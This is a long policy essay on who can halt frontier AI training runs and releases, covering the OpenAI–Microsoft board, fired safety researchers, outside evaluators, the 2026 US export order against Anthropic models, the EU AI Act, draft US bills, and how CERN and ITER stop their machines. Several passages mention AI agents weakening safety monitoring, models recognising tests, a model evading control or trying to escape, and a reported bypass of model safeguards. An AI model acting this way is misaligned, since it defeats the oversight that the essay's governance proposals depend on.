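In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about this in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it and later confirmed it. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

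The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. She also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but that Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found it had approved only one.

Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to run it in, so it could go ahead without the approval of the board it shared with OpenAI. A joint laboratory that gave its member states copies of a model would face the same problem, because a ministry could start using its copy before the safety board had met. Forethought's split key is meant to prevent that. Without such a lock, the board would at least need direct reports from the engineers who install the model in each country, rather than having to rely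 on a chance meeting as OpenAI's directors did.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have explained what became of their joint board. OpenAI's 2025 framework assigns approval to the company's leadership and oversight to a committee of its own board, and its summary of the process doesn't mention Microsoft.

### Whether staff and outsiders can object

Committees can act on a danger only if someone is willing to report it to them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an earlier version of its rules, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the newspaper is right, the advisory group has lost the people whose main job was to bring it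 evidence.

On 1 October, three days after the shelving became public, OpenAI said that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

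The safety researchers OpenAI fired published a letter a week later denying misconduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch, they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Two of these bodies recommend or oversee decisions to halt a model.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports that OpenAI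 said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give a more specific reason.

Nobody outside the company can settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing the secrets it wants to protect, and any laboratory needs some rule about confidential material. The researchers' warning about the effect on their former colleagues matters whichever account is true. An employee with a worrying test result may well decide to say nothing, knowing that three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information but not exactly what they did wrong.

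Outside evaluators could relieve some of that pressure. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

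The comparison with banks overstates the outside oversight of Anthropic. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to stop an activity, whereas the evaluators, as far as the companies have published, can only report. Redactions can also greatly weaken their reports before publication. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That may have been a reasonable precaution, but it left the public with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

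Employees and evaluators depend on monitoring to see what the models are doing, and OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

### What a laboratory owned by states could copy

OpenAI's rule for alarms would transfer best. It can stop a run within about an hour, does not need a delegate to be awake, and applies a default that the members could agree on in advance. The members would still have to decide who may restart the run. They would also have to provide computing time for the monitoring. This would be a burden for a laboratory like EFAI, which has a fixed allowance of public computing time and would have less left for research.

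The members could also agree that a new model must not behave worse than the last one on a fixed set of tests. A government that wanted a halt for strategic reasons could then get one only if the scores fell, and a government that wanted an early release could not simply call the tests unconvincing. But the first model would have no predecessor, so the members would have to start from a company's published results or set a minimum score. They would also need to replace tests that the models had learned to recognise, and either government could try to influence the choice of new ones.

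OpenAI's willingness to drop a finished model may be harder to reproduce. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready within about two months. EFAI will have computing time for only a few large runs a year, so if it shelved a model, it might have nothing else to show its governments for months. The director and the council would be under much more pressure to judge the results good enough.

A joint laboratory would do well to leave out the exceptions for competitors. A company has one group of leaders to judge whether it is ahead, but some of the governments voting on a joint laboratory's council would have national AI companies. Such a government could cite its national developer's progress as proof that the laboratory had fallen behind and must not pause. It could also claim that the laboratory was comfortably ahead, to win a pause that would let its developer catch up. A rule that depends only on what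 the model does in tests gives governments less to argue about.

Staff might be better protected in a laboratory founded by treaty. International organisations usually let employees appeal against dismissal to an administrative tribunal that management doesn't control, while the three OpenAI researchers turned to an open letter. Evaluators could report to all the member states at once, so that no government would have to rely on the director's summary. Redactions would be harder to agree on, because some of the states entitled to read the reports would be the competitors from whom a company like Anthropic wants to keep the evidence.

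The staff could also undermine a halt, as OpenAI's employees undermined their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Researchers who thought a joint laboratory's safety board too cautious could move to a company in one of the member states. The country with the strongest AI industry would gain the most from their departure, so the others would have reason to worry if its delegate kept voting to prolong a halt.

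Governments can also overrule companies, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. In a joint laboratory, a government with that power would also be one of the owners.

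## Stops ordered by governments

The US government stopped Anthropic's two most advanced models with a letter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A joint laboratory would also be located in some country, and that country's government could send a similar letter regardless of how the founders had divided the votes.

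### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department acted days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. It used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology to foreigners. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

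The ban covered all foreigners, including those living in the US. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the ban also covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut out everyone.

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce's own regulations also let it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had regularly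 sent private letters of this kind to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one so broad.

The government gave no public explanation. Anthropic said the concern was a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another American company had warned senior officials that researchers could access the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws and writing code to exploit them.

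On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but made no such exemption for Fable 5. Commerce ended all the controls on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records, and Anthropic brought Fable back worldwide on 1 July. The company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

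The same order would do more harm in a joint laboratory. If Forethought's nine-country project trained its models in the US, a ban on foreigners would lock out staff from the other eight founding countries while the Americans kept working. Training could continue, and the host would gain sole control of the model without a vote. It could then readmit its partners on whatever terms it liked. The host would have less to gain from an order that shut down the machines for everyone, because it would lose access too.

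### What critics and defenders made of it

Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. As Just Security recounts, the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Commerce did not restrict any other American developer in this way. The administration had also boasted of its hands-off approach to AI. The reported complaint by another company also raises the possibility that a competitor used the government to slow Anthropic down, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

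Mayer Brown makes the strongest case for the government. The firm wrote that the hacking abilities reported in the press gave the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence a factual basis in the public record. Officials also pressed OpenAI, which agreed in late June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model at first to partners vetted by the government, the German broadcaster DW reported. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic was the only target, although OpenAI received a request before launching its model and Anthropic received a ban after launching its own.

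Anthropic did not object to the principle either. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Most of the criticism was about how the government carried out the ban. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, in remarks PYMNTS quoted from Politico.

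Others thought the ban achieved little. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while users could find comparable abilities in other models. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) warns that such moves could give Chinese rivals a victory.

Whether the safety worry was genuine depends largely on whether other models had the same weaknesses, as Anthropic claimed. If they did, it is hard to see why only one company had to withdraw its products. Outsiders could have tested the claim if Commerce had published its evidence. The partners in a joint laboratory should insist on seeing the evidence behind any order from the host government, even if the public can't see it.

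### Halting first and arguing later

The legal argument behind the letter was weak in places. Customers use these models remotely and never receive a copy. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using country-specific rules to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

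An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, but the case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. An order of doubtful legality can therefore stop a model for as long as the government needs. An 18-day stop would equal almost a fifth of a 100-day training run and, at $10 million a day, waste $180 million.

The government has since built a more permanent arrangement. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress. But after the events of June, a developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

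Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, lists what this leaves unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, member states of a joint laboratory in the US could not examine the model they had paid for.

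### The European Union's power over models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 93 the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

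The European Commission has been able to use its power to withdraw models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model first, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. Before making a request, the office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case. These steps give the developer a fair chance to reply, but are likely to take weeks or months. The 2026 amendments known as the digital omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and left the power to withdraw models in place.

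Article 93 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to a training run still in progress. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model makes sense only once customers can get it. A model that a laboratory uses purely for its own work also falls largely outside the rules.

The Commission can still learn about a run before it ends. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, a danger on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, so the Commission expects developers to assess the model's risks during training. The Commission could raise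 concerns then, and a developer that wanted to sell the model in Europe would be unwise to ignore them.

EFAI could soon cross the threshold. Its computing allowance could support a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission would then regulate a laboratory that it helped to found and whose assembly it attends. It would have better access to information than any other regulator, and an interest in the laboratory's success.

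### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's experience in June may help explain the draft bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The company said the bill reflected the policy framework it had promoted since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could bar the release or use of a model only when it threatened a disaster that was both foreseeable and imminent, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

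*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a bill that would let a federal judge in Washington, DC, halt a model for 45 days. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would first assess the model. An evaluator who found a danger covered by the bill would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince the judge.

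In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a test that heavily favours the developer. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the judge would have no matching duty to weigh the harm of not ordering a halt. The bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Hashim thinks it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

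Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. That fear was understandable after June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised to revise the wording on state laws.

The draft would do little to stop a joint laboratory's training runs. It covers release and use, so Commerce would have no grounds to go to court over a dangerous model still in training unless staff were already using it. It also sets thresholds of 10²⁵ operations and $500 million in revenue. If a developer had to exceed both, a non-profit laboratory with few sales would be exempt however powerful its models were.

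### Amodei's plan to block training

Six weeks after the leak, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a much stronger law. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) sets out the details. Government agencies, or firms they license, would test frontier models. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would set levels of ability that a model may not exceed without matching safeguards, and it would not have to show that disaster was imminent. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

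This resembles the responsible scaling policies that companies write for themselves, except that an agency would judge whether the developer had met the conditions. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power that developers may use for research. He now prefers to use levels of ability because they reward a developer for making its models safer.

The plan would also require a company that trains a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. During the wait, staff could test the new model while older ones continued to help with research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own models.

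In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude. One 14-day wait per generation would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström would rather stop altogether. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first.

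*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly response to the proposals outside Anthropic. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a leading developer could gain from rules that its smaller rivals find expensive. But the speed limit would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its competitors, since it applies to whoever has just trained a much stronger model.

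A joint laboratory could adopt such a wait more easily than most other limits, because it would start automatically, without a vote, and no member could time it to hurt a rival. The founders would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or the laboratory could take many small steps and never trigger the wait. They would also have to accept that developers outside the treaty might not wait.

### How much proof to require

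| Power | What the government must show | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | An unacceptable risk, in its own judgement | Access by foreigners |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Supply of the model in the EU |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a judge | Release or use, for 45 days |
| Amodei's plan | Abilities above a set level without matching safeguards | Release or training |

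The export order took effect within a day because Commerce did not have to convince anyone else. The draft bill would prevent a repeat of that, but it would also make stops slower. An evaluator would have to finish an assessment, Commerce would have to write a petition, and a judge would have to understand it, while a model that is trying to escape may need only an hour.

Besides adding delay, a judge might refuse a halt that is worth calling. A halt is worth calling if the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose the harm would be $1 billion, the smallest financial loss that the draft bill covers, and halting a training run costs $10 million a day. A two-week halt costs $140 million, so it is worth calling if the harm is more than 14 per cent likely and the halt would prevent it. A judge who wanted the harm to be more likely than not would refuse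 the halt even at 30 per cent.

A full 45-day halt would cost $450 million. If the possible harm were $1 billion, the halt would be worth its cost once the probability of that harm exceeded 45 per cent, which is close to the judge's standard. If the possible harm were $10 billion, the threshold would be 4.5 per cent. A standard of proof that suits the smallest disaster is therefore far too strict for a large one.

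Lowering the standard makes abuse easier, because a government would need only one expert willing to put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent. The best compromise is probably to require more proof for longer halts, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. A government could stop a run for three days on its own judgement, for two weeks if it gave its evidence to an independent panel, and for longer only if it convinced a court.

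US federal courts normally limit an emergency order made without hearing the other side to 14 days. Under the same limit, Commerce would have had to justify its ban by 26 June or let it lapse. Anthropic could then have argued that other models had the same weaknesses. The government would still have had two weeks to deal with a real emergency.

### Immunity, or a seat in several countries

The founders could try to protect the laboratory from the host government's orders by giving it the immunities of an international organisation. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges protects UN premises and property from interference by a host's government, courts or legislature. It also exempts the UN from restrictions on what it exports for its official use. A laboratory with the same terms could argue that an export order did not apply to it. But if its immunity rested only on the US International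 Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president could withdraw it.

Immunity also needs someone to enforce it. In 1988 the US government tried to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York under a new act of Congress. The International Court of Justice advised that the US had to accept arbitration under its headquarters agreement with the UN, but the attorney general refused. About three months after the act took effect, a federal judge ruled that it did not override the agreement. The government gave up, and the mission stayed open only because an American court had enforced the treaty.

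A host government could also avoid the question of immunity by writing to someone who has none. Under Forethought's plan, an American company would employ the engineers, so the Commerce Department could send its letter to that company. The government could also press the chip supplier to stop repairs, or refuse visas to foreign staff. The treaty would have to protect contractors and suppliers too, and even then it could not force an electricity company to ignore its own government.

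If the laboratory's software copied every saved state to a data centre in another country, engineers there could resume a run that the host government had stopped. The copies would have to leave before the order arrived, because the letter of 12 June also required a licence for transferring the models. If the second site had half as many chips, the rest of the run would take about twice as long. American law also applies to some American technology abroad, but it is much harder to enforce against a machine in the Netherlands than one in Texas.

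A second site gives thieves another target, and if one run were spread across both sites, either host could interrupt it. It could also let the laboratory escape a well-founded order. If the host's experts found that a model was dangerous, an ambitious director could continue the run abroad. Full immunity carries the same risk, because if the laboratory's own management is the problem, the police may be the only people left who can stop it. When France agreed to host ITER, the international fusion reactor being built in Provence, it kept its nuclear regulator's authority over the project.

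The founders could instead give the host a narrow power to halt training. The host might stop the machines for 72 hours if the order also applied to its own citizens and every member received the evidence at once. During those hours nobody, including the host, could copy or use the saved states. To extend the halt, the host would have to persuade the other members or a tribunal that the treaty had already set up.

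## How CERN and ITER stop their machines

CERN and ITER are both run jointly by several states, but they give their host governments very different powers. At CERN, the French and Swiss authorities can inspect and object, but the laboratory decides when its machines run. At ITER, the fusion reactor that seven partners are building in Provence, the French nuclear regulator can refuse to let work continue, as it did in January 2022. European plans for a "CERN for AI" are named after the laboratory whose host governments have less power over it.

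### From the interlock to the council

CERN's biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collides two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. At its design energy, each beam carries about 360 megajoules, enough to melt half a tonne of copper. An automatic system protects the machine if a beam goes astray, because nobody could react fast enough.

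More than 3,600 monitors around the ring measure particles that escape from the beams. When a reading exceeds its threshold, the system uses magnets to steer both beams out of the ring and into large blocks that absorb them. The fastest monitors need 40 microseconds to detect a fault, about half the time a proton takes to go round the ring, according to Apollonio and colleagues. In the worst case, removing the beams takes another three turns, or about 270 microseconds. Other detectors, which take between 100 microseconds and a millisecond, provide a backup.

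This interlock lets the beams circulate only while every connected system keeps signalling that it is safe to continue. If any signal stops, even because of a broken cable, the beams leave the ring. The expiring chip licences that Petrie and colleagues propose follow the same principle. Operators may override some of the signals while the beams are too weak to do damage, but the overrides lapse once the beams get stronger. An AI laboratory could copy that rule by letting staff switch off a monitor during a small experiment but never during a large run.

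The operators in the control room can also dump the beams by hand. They don't have to justify it first, because a mistaken dump loses little time. Refilling the ring takes about 10 minutes and bringing the beams to full energy takes another 20, plus the time to reset the machine. Increasing the number of protons takes much longer. After a long shutdown the operators do it in steps, and specialists in machine protection review each step before allowing the next. These reviews work like hold points, except that the reviewers belong to the same organisation as the operators.

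CERN's health, safety and environment unit is above the operators. Arregui Rementeria explains in *Cryogenic safety organisation at CERN* (2016) that major installations need the unit's clearance at the design stage, before they operate and before anyone dismantles them. By refusing clearance, the unit can keep a new installation from starting. He also lists inspections and audits among its duties, but not stopping a machine that is already running. For some hazards, CERN's safety rules themselves require work to stop. For example, a research group that measures too much benzene or lead must stop work at once until it has protected everyone exposed, even if this is inconvenient for the experiment.

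The unit reports to the director-general, who is ultimately responsible for safety under CERN's *Safety Policy*. According to Goehring-Crinon's *The CERN Safety Policy and Organization in matters of Safety* (2017), the director-general also appoints the managers responsible for operating the accelerators safely. The director-general can therefore end up deciding a dispute between the safety unit and physicists who want to run the machine, while also being judged by the council on scientific results. Radiation is a partial exception, because a specialist group has exclusive responsibility for protecting people from it.

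Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, so Germany, which contributed about a fifth of the budget in 2022, had the same vote as Slovakia. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so no state can block or impose a halt alone, as the US could in Forethought's project. The council usually meets four times a year and tries to get close to unanimity. It would be poorly suited to handling an emergency, but it seldom has to because of CERN's other layers.

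### What France and Switzerland can ask for

CERN's member states gave it immunities so that no single government could interfere with its work. National courts have no jurisdiction over the laboratory, and national officials need the director-general's approval to enter the site. France licenses nuclear reactors individually, but CERN is not on its list of nuclear installations, as Roy (2007) pointed out in a presentation on the LHC.

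The beams still make some equipment radioactive, which concerns CERN's neighbours. For years CERN had separate radiation agreements with France and Switzerland. In a proposal to its council, CERN (2010) explained that different rules therefore applied on each side of the border to what was technically a single installation. The three parties replaced the separate agreements with one, which the chairman of the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, signed for France in November 2010. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) described it as a formal framework for the host countries' monitoring.

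Under the agreement, CERN writes its own safety rules, and the two national authorities certify that these protect people as well as their own regulations would. The three sides meet at least twice a year. The authorities agree with CERN on the dates and subjects of their visits, and they can arrange extra visits if needed. CERN must report significant events immediately. After a visit, the authorities may send observations and requests, and CERN must respond.

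The authorities can veto a few matters, such as how CERN disposes of radioactive waste and how it calculates people's radiation exposure, but they have no general power to order a shutdown. A dispute over the agreement goes to the president of CERN's council, then possibly to the whole council, and finally to a single arbitrator.

One article preserves either government's right to take appropriate measures to protect its own security, which may include "requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". The article doesn't specify whether CERN would have to agree, but CERN would find it hard to refuse France because it gets most of its electricity from the French grid.

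Certification could help EFAI, the European AI laboratory, which will run its work on public computers in several countries. If each government applied its own safety rules to the machines on its territory, a training run might be legal on one cluster and forbidden on another. The laboratory could instead write one set of rules for all the national authorities to certify. It would still need to settle who could order a stop when the rules failed.

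### The helium accident

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beams circled the LHC, engineers were testing its electrical circuits with no beam in the ring. A faulty joint between two magnets overheated, and an electric arc punctured the vessel that held the liquid helium coolant. About six tonnes of helium escaped, and the pressure pushed magnets weighing tens of tonnes off their supports. Nobody was in that part of the tunnel. CERN later brought 53 magnets to the surface for repair or replacement.

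The interlocks did not prevent the 2008 accident at CERN's Large Hadron Collider because the equipment monitoring the electrical joints between magnets was not sensitive enough to detect the rising resistance. CERN's designers had prepared carefully for a stray beam, but the damage came from a connection carrying an ordinary test current. An AI laboratory's automatic alarms would have the same limitation, since they can only measure what their designers thought to measure.

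CERN's management decided when to restart. It first expected the shutdown to last at least two months, then postponed the restart to spring 2009 and later to the summer. Engineers met in Chamonix in February 2009 and recommended a further delay, which management accepted within days. Beams returned on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the accident. The member states paid for the repairs, but the council did not take over the decision.

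Tests had found more doubtful joints, so management also decided to restart the machine at reduced energy. In August 2009 CERN announced that the LHC would first run at 3.5 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam, half its design energy. It ran at no more than 4 TeV until engineers strengthened the joints during a two-year shutdown, and restarted in 2015 at 6.5 TeV. A council divided over a paused AI run could consider a similar compromise, such as letting the model resume training without access to the tools that caused the alarm.

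CERN was cautious even though each month of repairs gave a rival more time. Fermilab, near Chicago, was searching for the same particle, the Higgs boson, with an older collider called the Tevatron. A hurried restart could have destroyed CERN's own machine, which gave the laboratory a reason to wait. An AI laboratory that restarted too early, however, might harm people elsewhere without damaging its own chips.

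### Fears that the collider would destroy the Earth

Some people worried that the LHC could cause a far larger accident. Under a few speculative theories, the collider could create microscopic black holes, and critics asked what would happen if one stayed in the Earth and grew instead of evaporating as physicists expected. Others feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

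CERN commissioned a safety study in 2003 and another in 2008. Five physicists wrote the second, four of them from CERN's own theory group. They argued mainly that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been striking the Earth at higher energies than the LHC's for billions of years. They estimated that these collisions had already amounted to about 100,000 LHC research programmes without destroying the planet.

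Critics pointed out that anything a cosmic ray creates flies on at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the planet, whereas two beams colliding head-on could leave a black hole moving slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was one of the five authors, replied in a separate paper that white dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would trap even the fast-moving black holes that cosmic rays might create in them. Many of these stars are billions of years old, and they would not have lasted if such black holes were dangerous.

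CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of scientists from outside the staff who advise the council, endorsed the study. The study's physics was strong and did not depend on the theory of black hole evaporation being right. But the organisation that wanted to run the machine had chosen the people who judged its safety, and the reviewers came from the same field.

In March 2008 two opponents of the LHC, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued the US Department of Energy and CERN in Hawaii to stop the machine until it had undergone an environmental assessment under American law. The judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that the LHC was not a "major federal action" covered by the law because the US had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not control the machine. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found the feared harm speculative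 and added that a ruling against the American government would not affect CERN's operation of the collider.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order within days of receiving it in August 2008. In Germany, a citizen asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government use its seat at CERN to act against the experiments. The court refused in February 2010 because she had not coherently explained how the collisions could cause the disaster she feared. It held that even a feared harm as large as the destruction of the Earth did not excuse her from showing at least a hypothetically conceivable link.

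Eric Johnson, an American law professor, criticised this outcome in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). He argued that a judge can't settle a dispute in particle physics but can examine how the experts reached their conclusion, including whether they had a stake in it. He worried that the courts' usual tests would let an extremely dangerous experiment go ahead if its sponsors had the best-qualified witnesses.

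Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a related point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only if its reasoning is correct. The overall chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Ord and his colleagues were not claiming that the LHC was dangerous, and several independent arguments are less likely to share a flaw. Their point matters more for an AI safety case, whose reasoning is far less settled than the physics of cosmic rays.

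No independent body could have ordered CERN to wait. The radiation authorities dealt only with radiation, and the courts lacked jurisdiction or evidence. France or Switzerland could have invoked its own security, but would probably have asked the same physicists for advice. The LHC has since run for years without harm, as the safety study predicted, but the procedure would have been the same if the study had been wrong.

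### Why an international reactor obeys French law

ITER, by contrast, must respect its host state's laws on public health, workplace safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment, among other subjects. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US signed its founding agreement in 2006. The agreement gave the ITER Organization its own legal personality, but Article 14, which appears in the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), requires it to respect these laws.

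ITER's radioactivity explains much of the difference from CERN. ITER is meant to show that fusing two forms of hydrogen can release large amounts of energy. One of them, tritium, is radioactive, and neutrons from the reaction will make the machine radioactive too. A leak would harm people in the surrounding villages, and France will take over the plant to dismantle it when the experiments end. The French government would have struggled to justify looser rules for a foreign-funded reactor than for a French one. The partners also gained a complete set of safety rules and an experienced regulator without having to negotiate either.

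ASN was independent of the French government. Five commissioners headed it, serving non-renewable six-year terms, and ministers could not tell them how to rule on a licence. In 2025 ASN merged with its advisory institute to form ASNR.

France authorised ITER's construction in 2012. A year later ASN, the country's nuclear regulator, set a series of hold points. Perrier (2022), who headed ITER's safety and quality department, describes one in *Tokamak assembly hold point*. It prevented ITER from welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, until ASN approved. ITER considered that weld irreversible.

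### The regulator refuses

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN, France's nuclear safety authority, for permission to start assembling its ring-shaped reactor (the tokamak) inside the container that surrounds it (the cryostat). ASN had a year to examine the file. Its chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused on 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, in the letter *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

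Several of the grounds concerned radiation. ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's life than its designers had to allow for, and its radiation maps did not properly account for materials growing more radioactive with use. The shielding design was also unfinished. More shielding would add weight, and *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (Physics Today, 2022) reported that ASN feared the total might exceed the 140,000 tons the earthquake-resistant foundation could carry. ITER's model of the building left out recent changes in weight, although part of the base slab had already come away from some of its supports. It also left out some extreme cases, such as a very strong earthquake.

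The other problem was that the first two vessel sections did not have quite the right shape where they were meant to join, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welding would work. Doroszczuk urged ITER not to do anything to the sections that would be hard to reverse, and recommended a thorough design review with outside contributors before ITER applied again.

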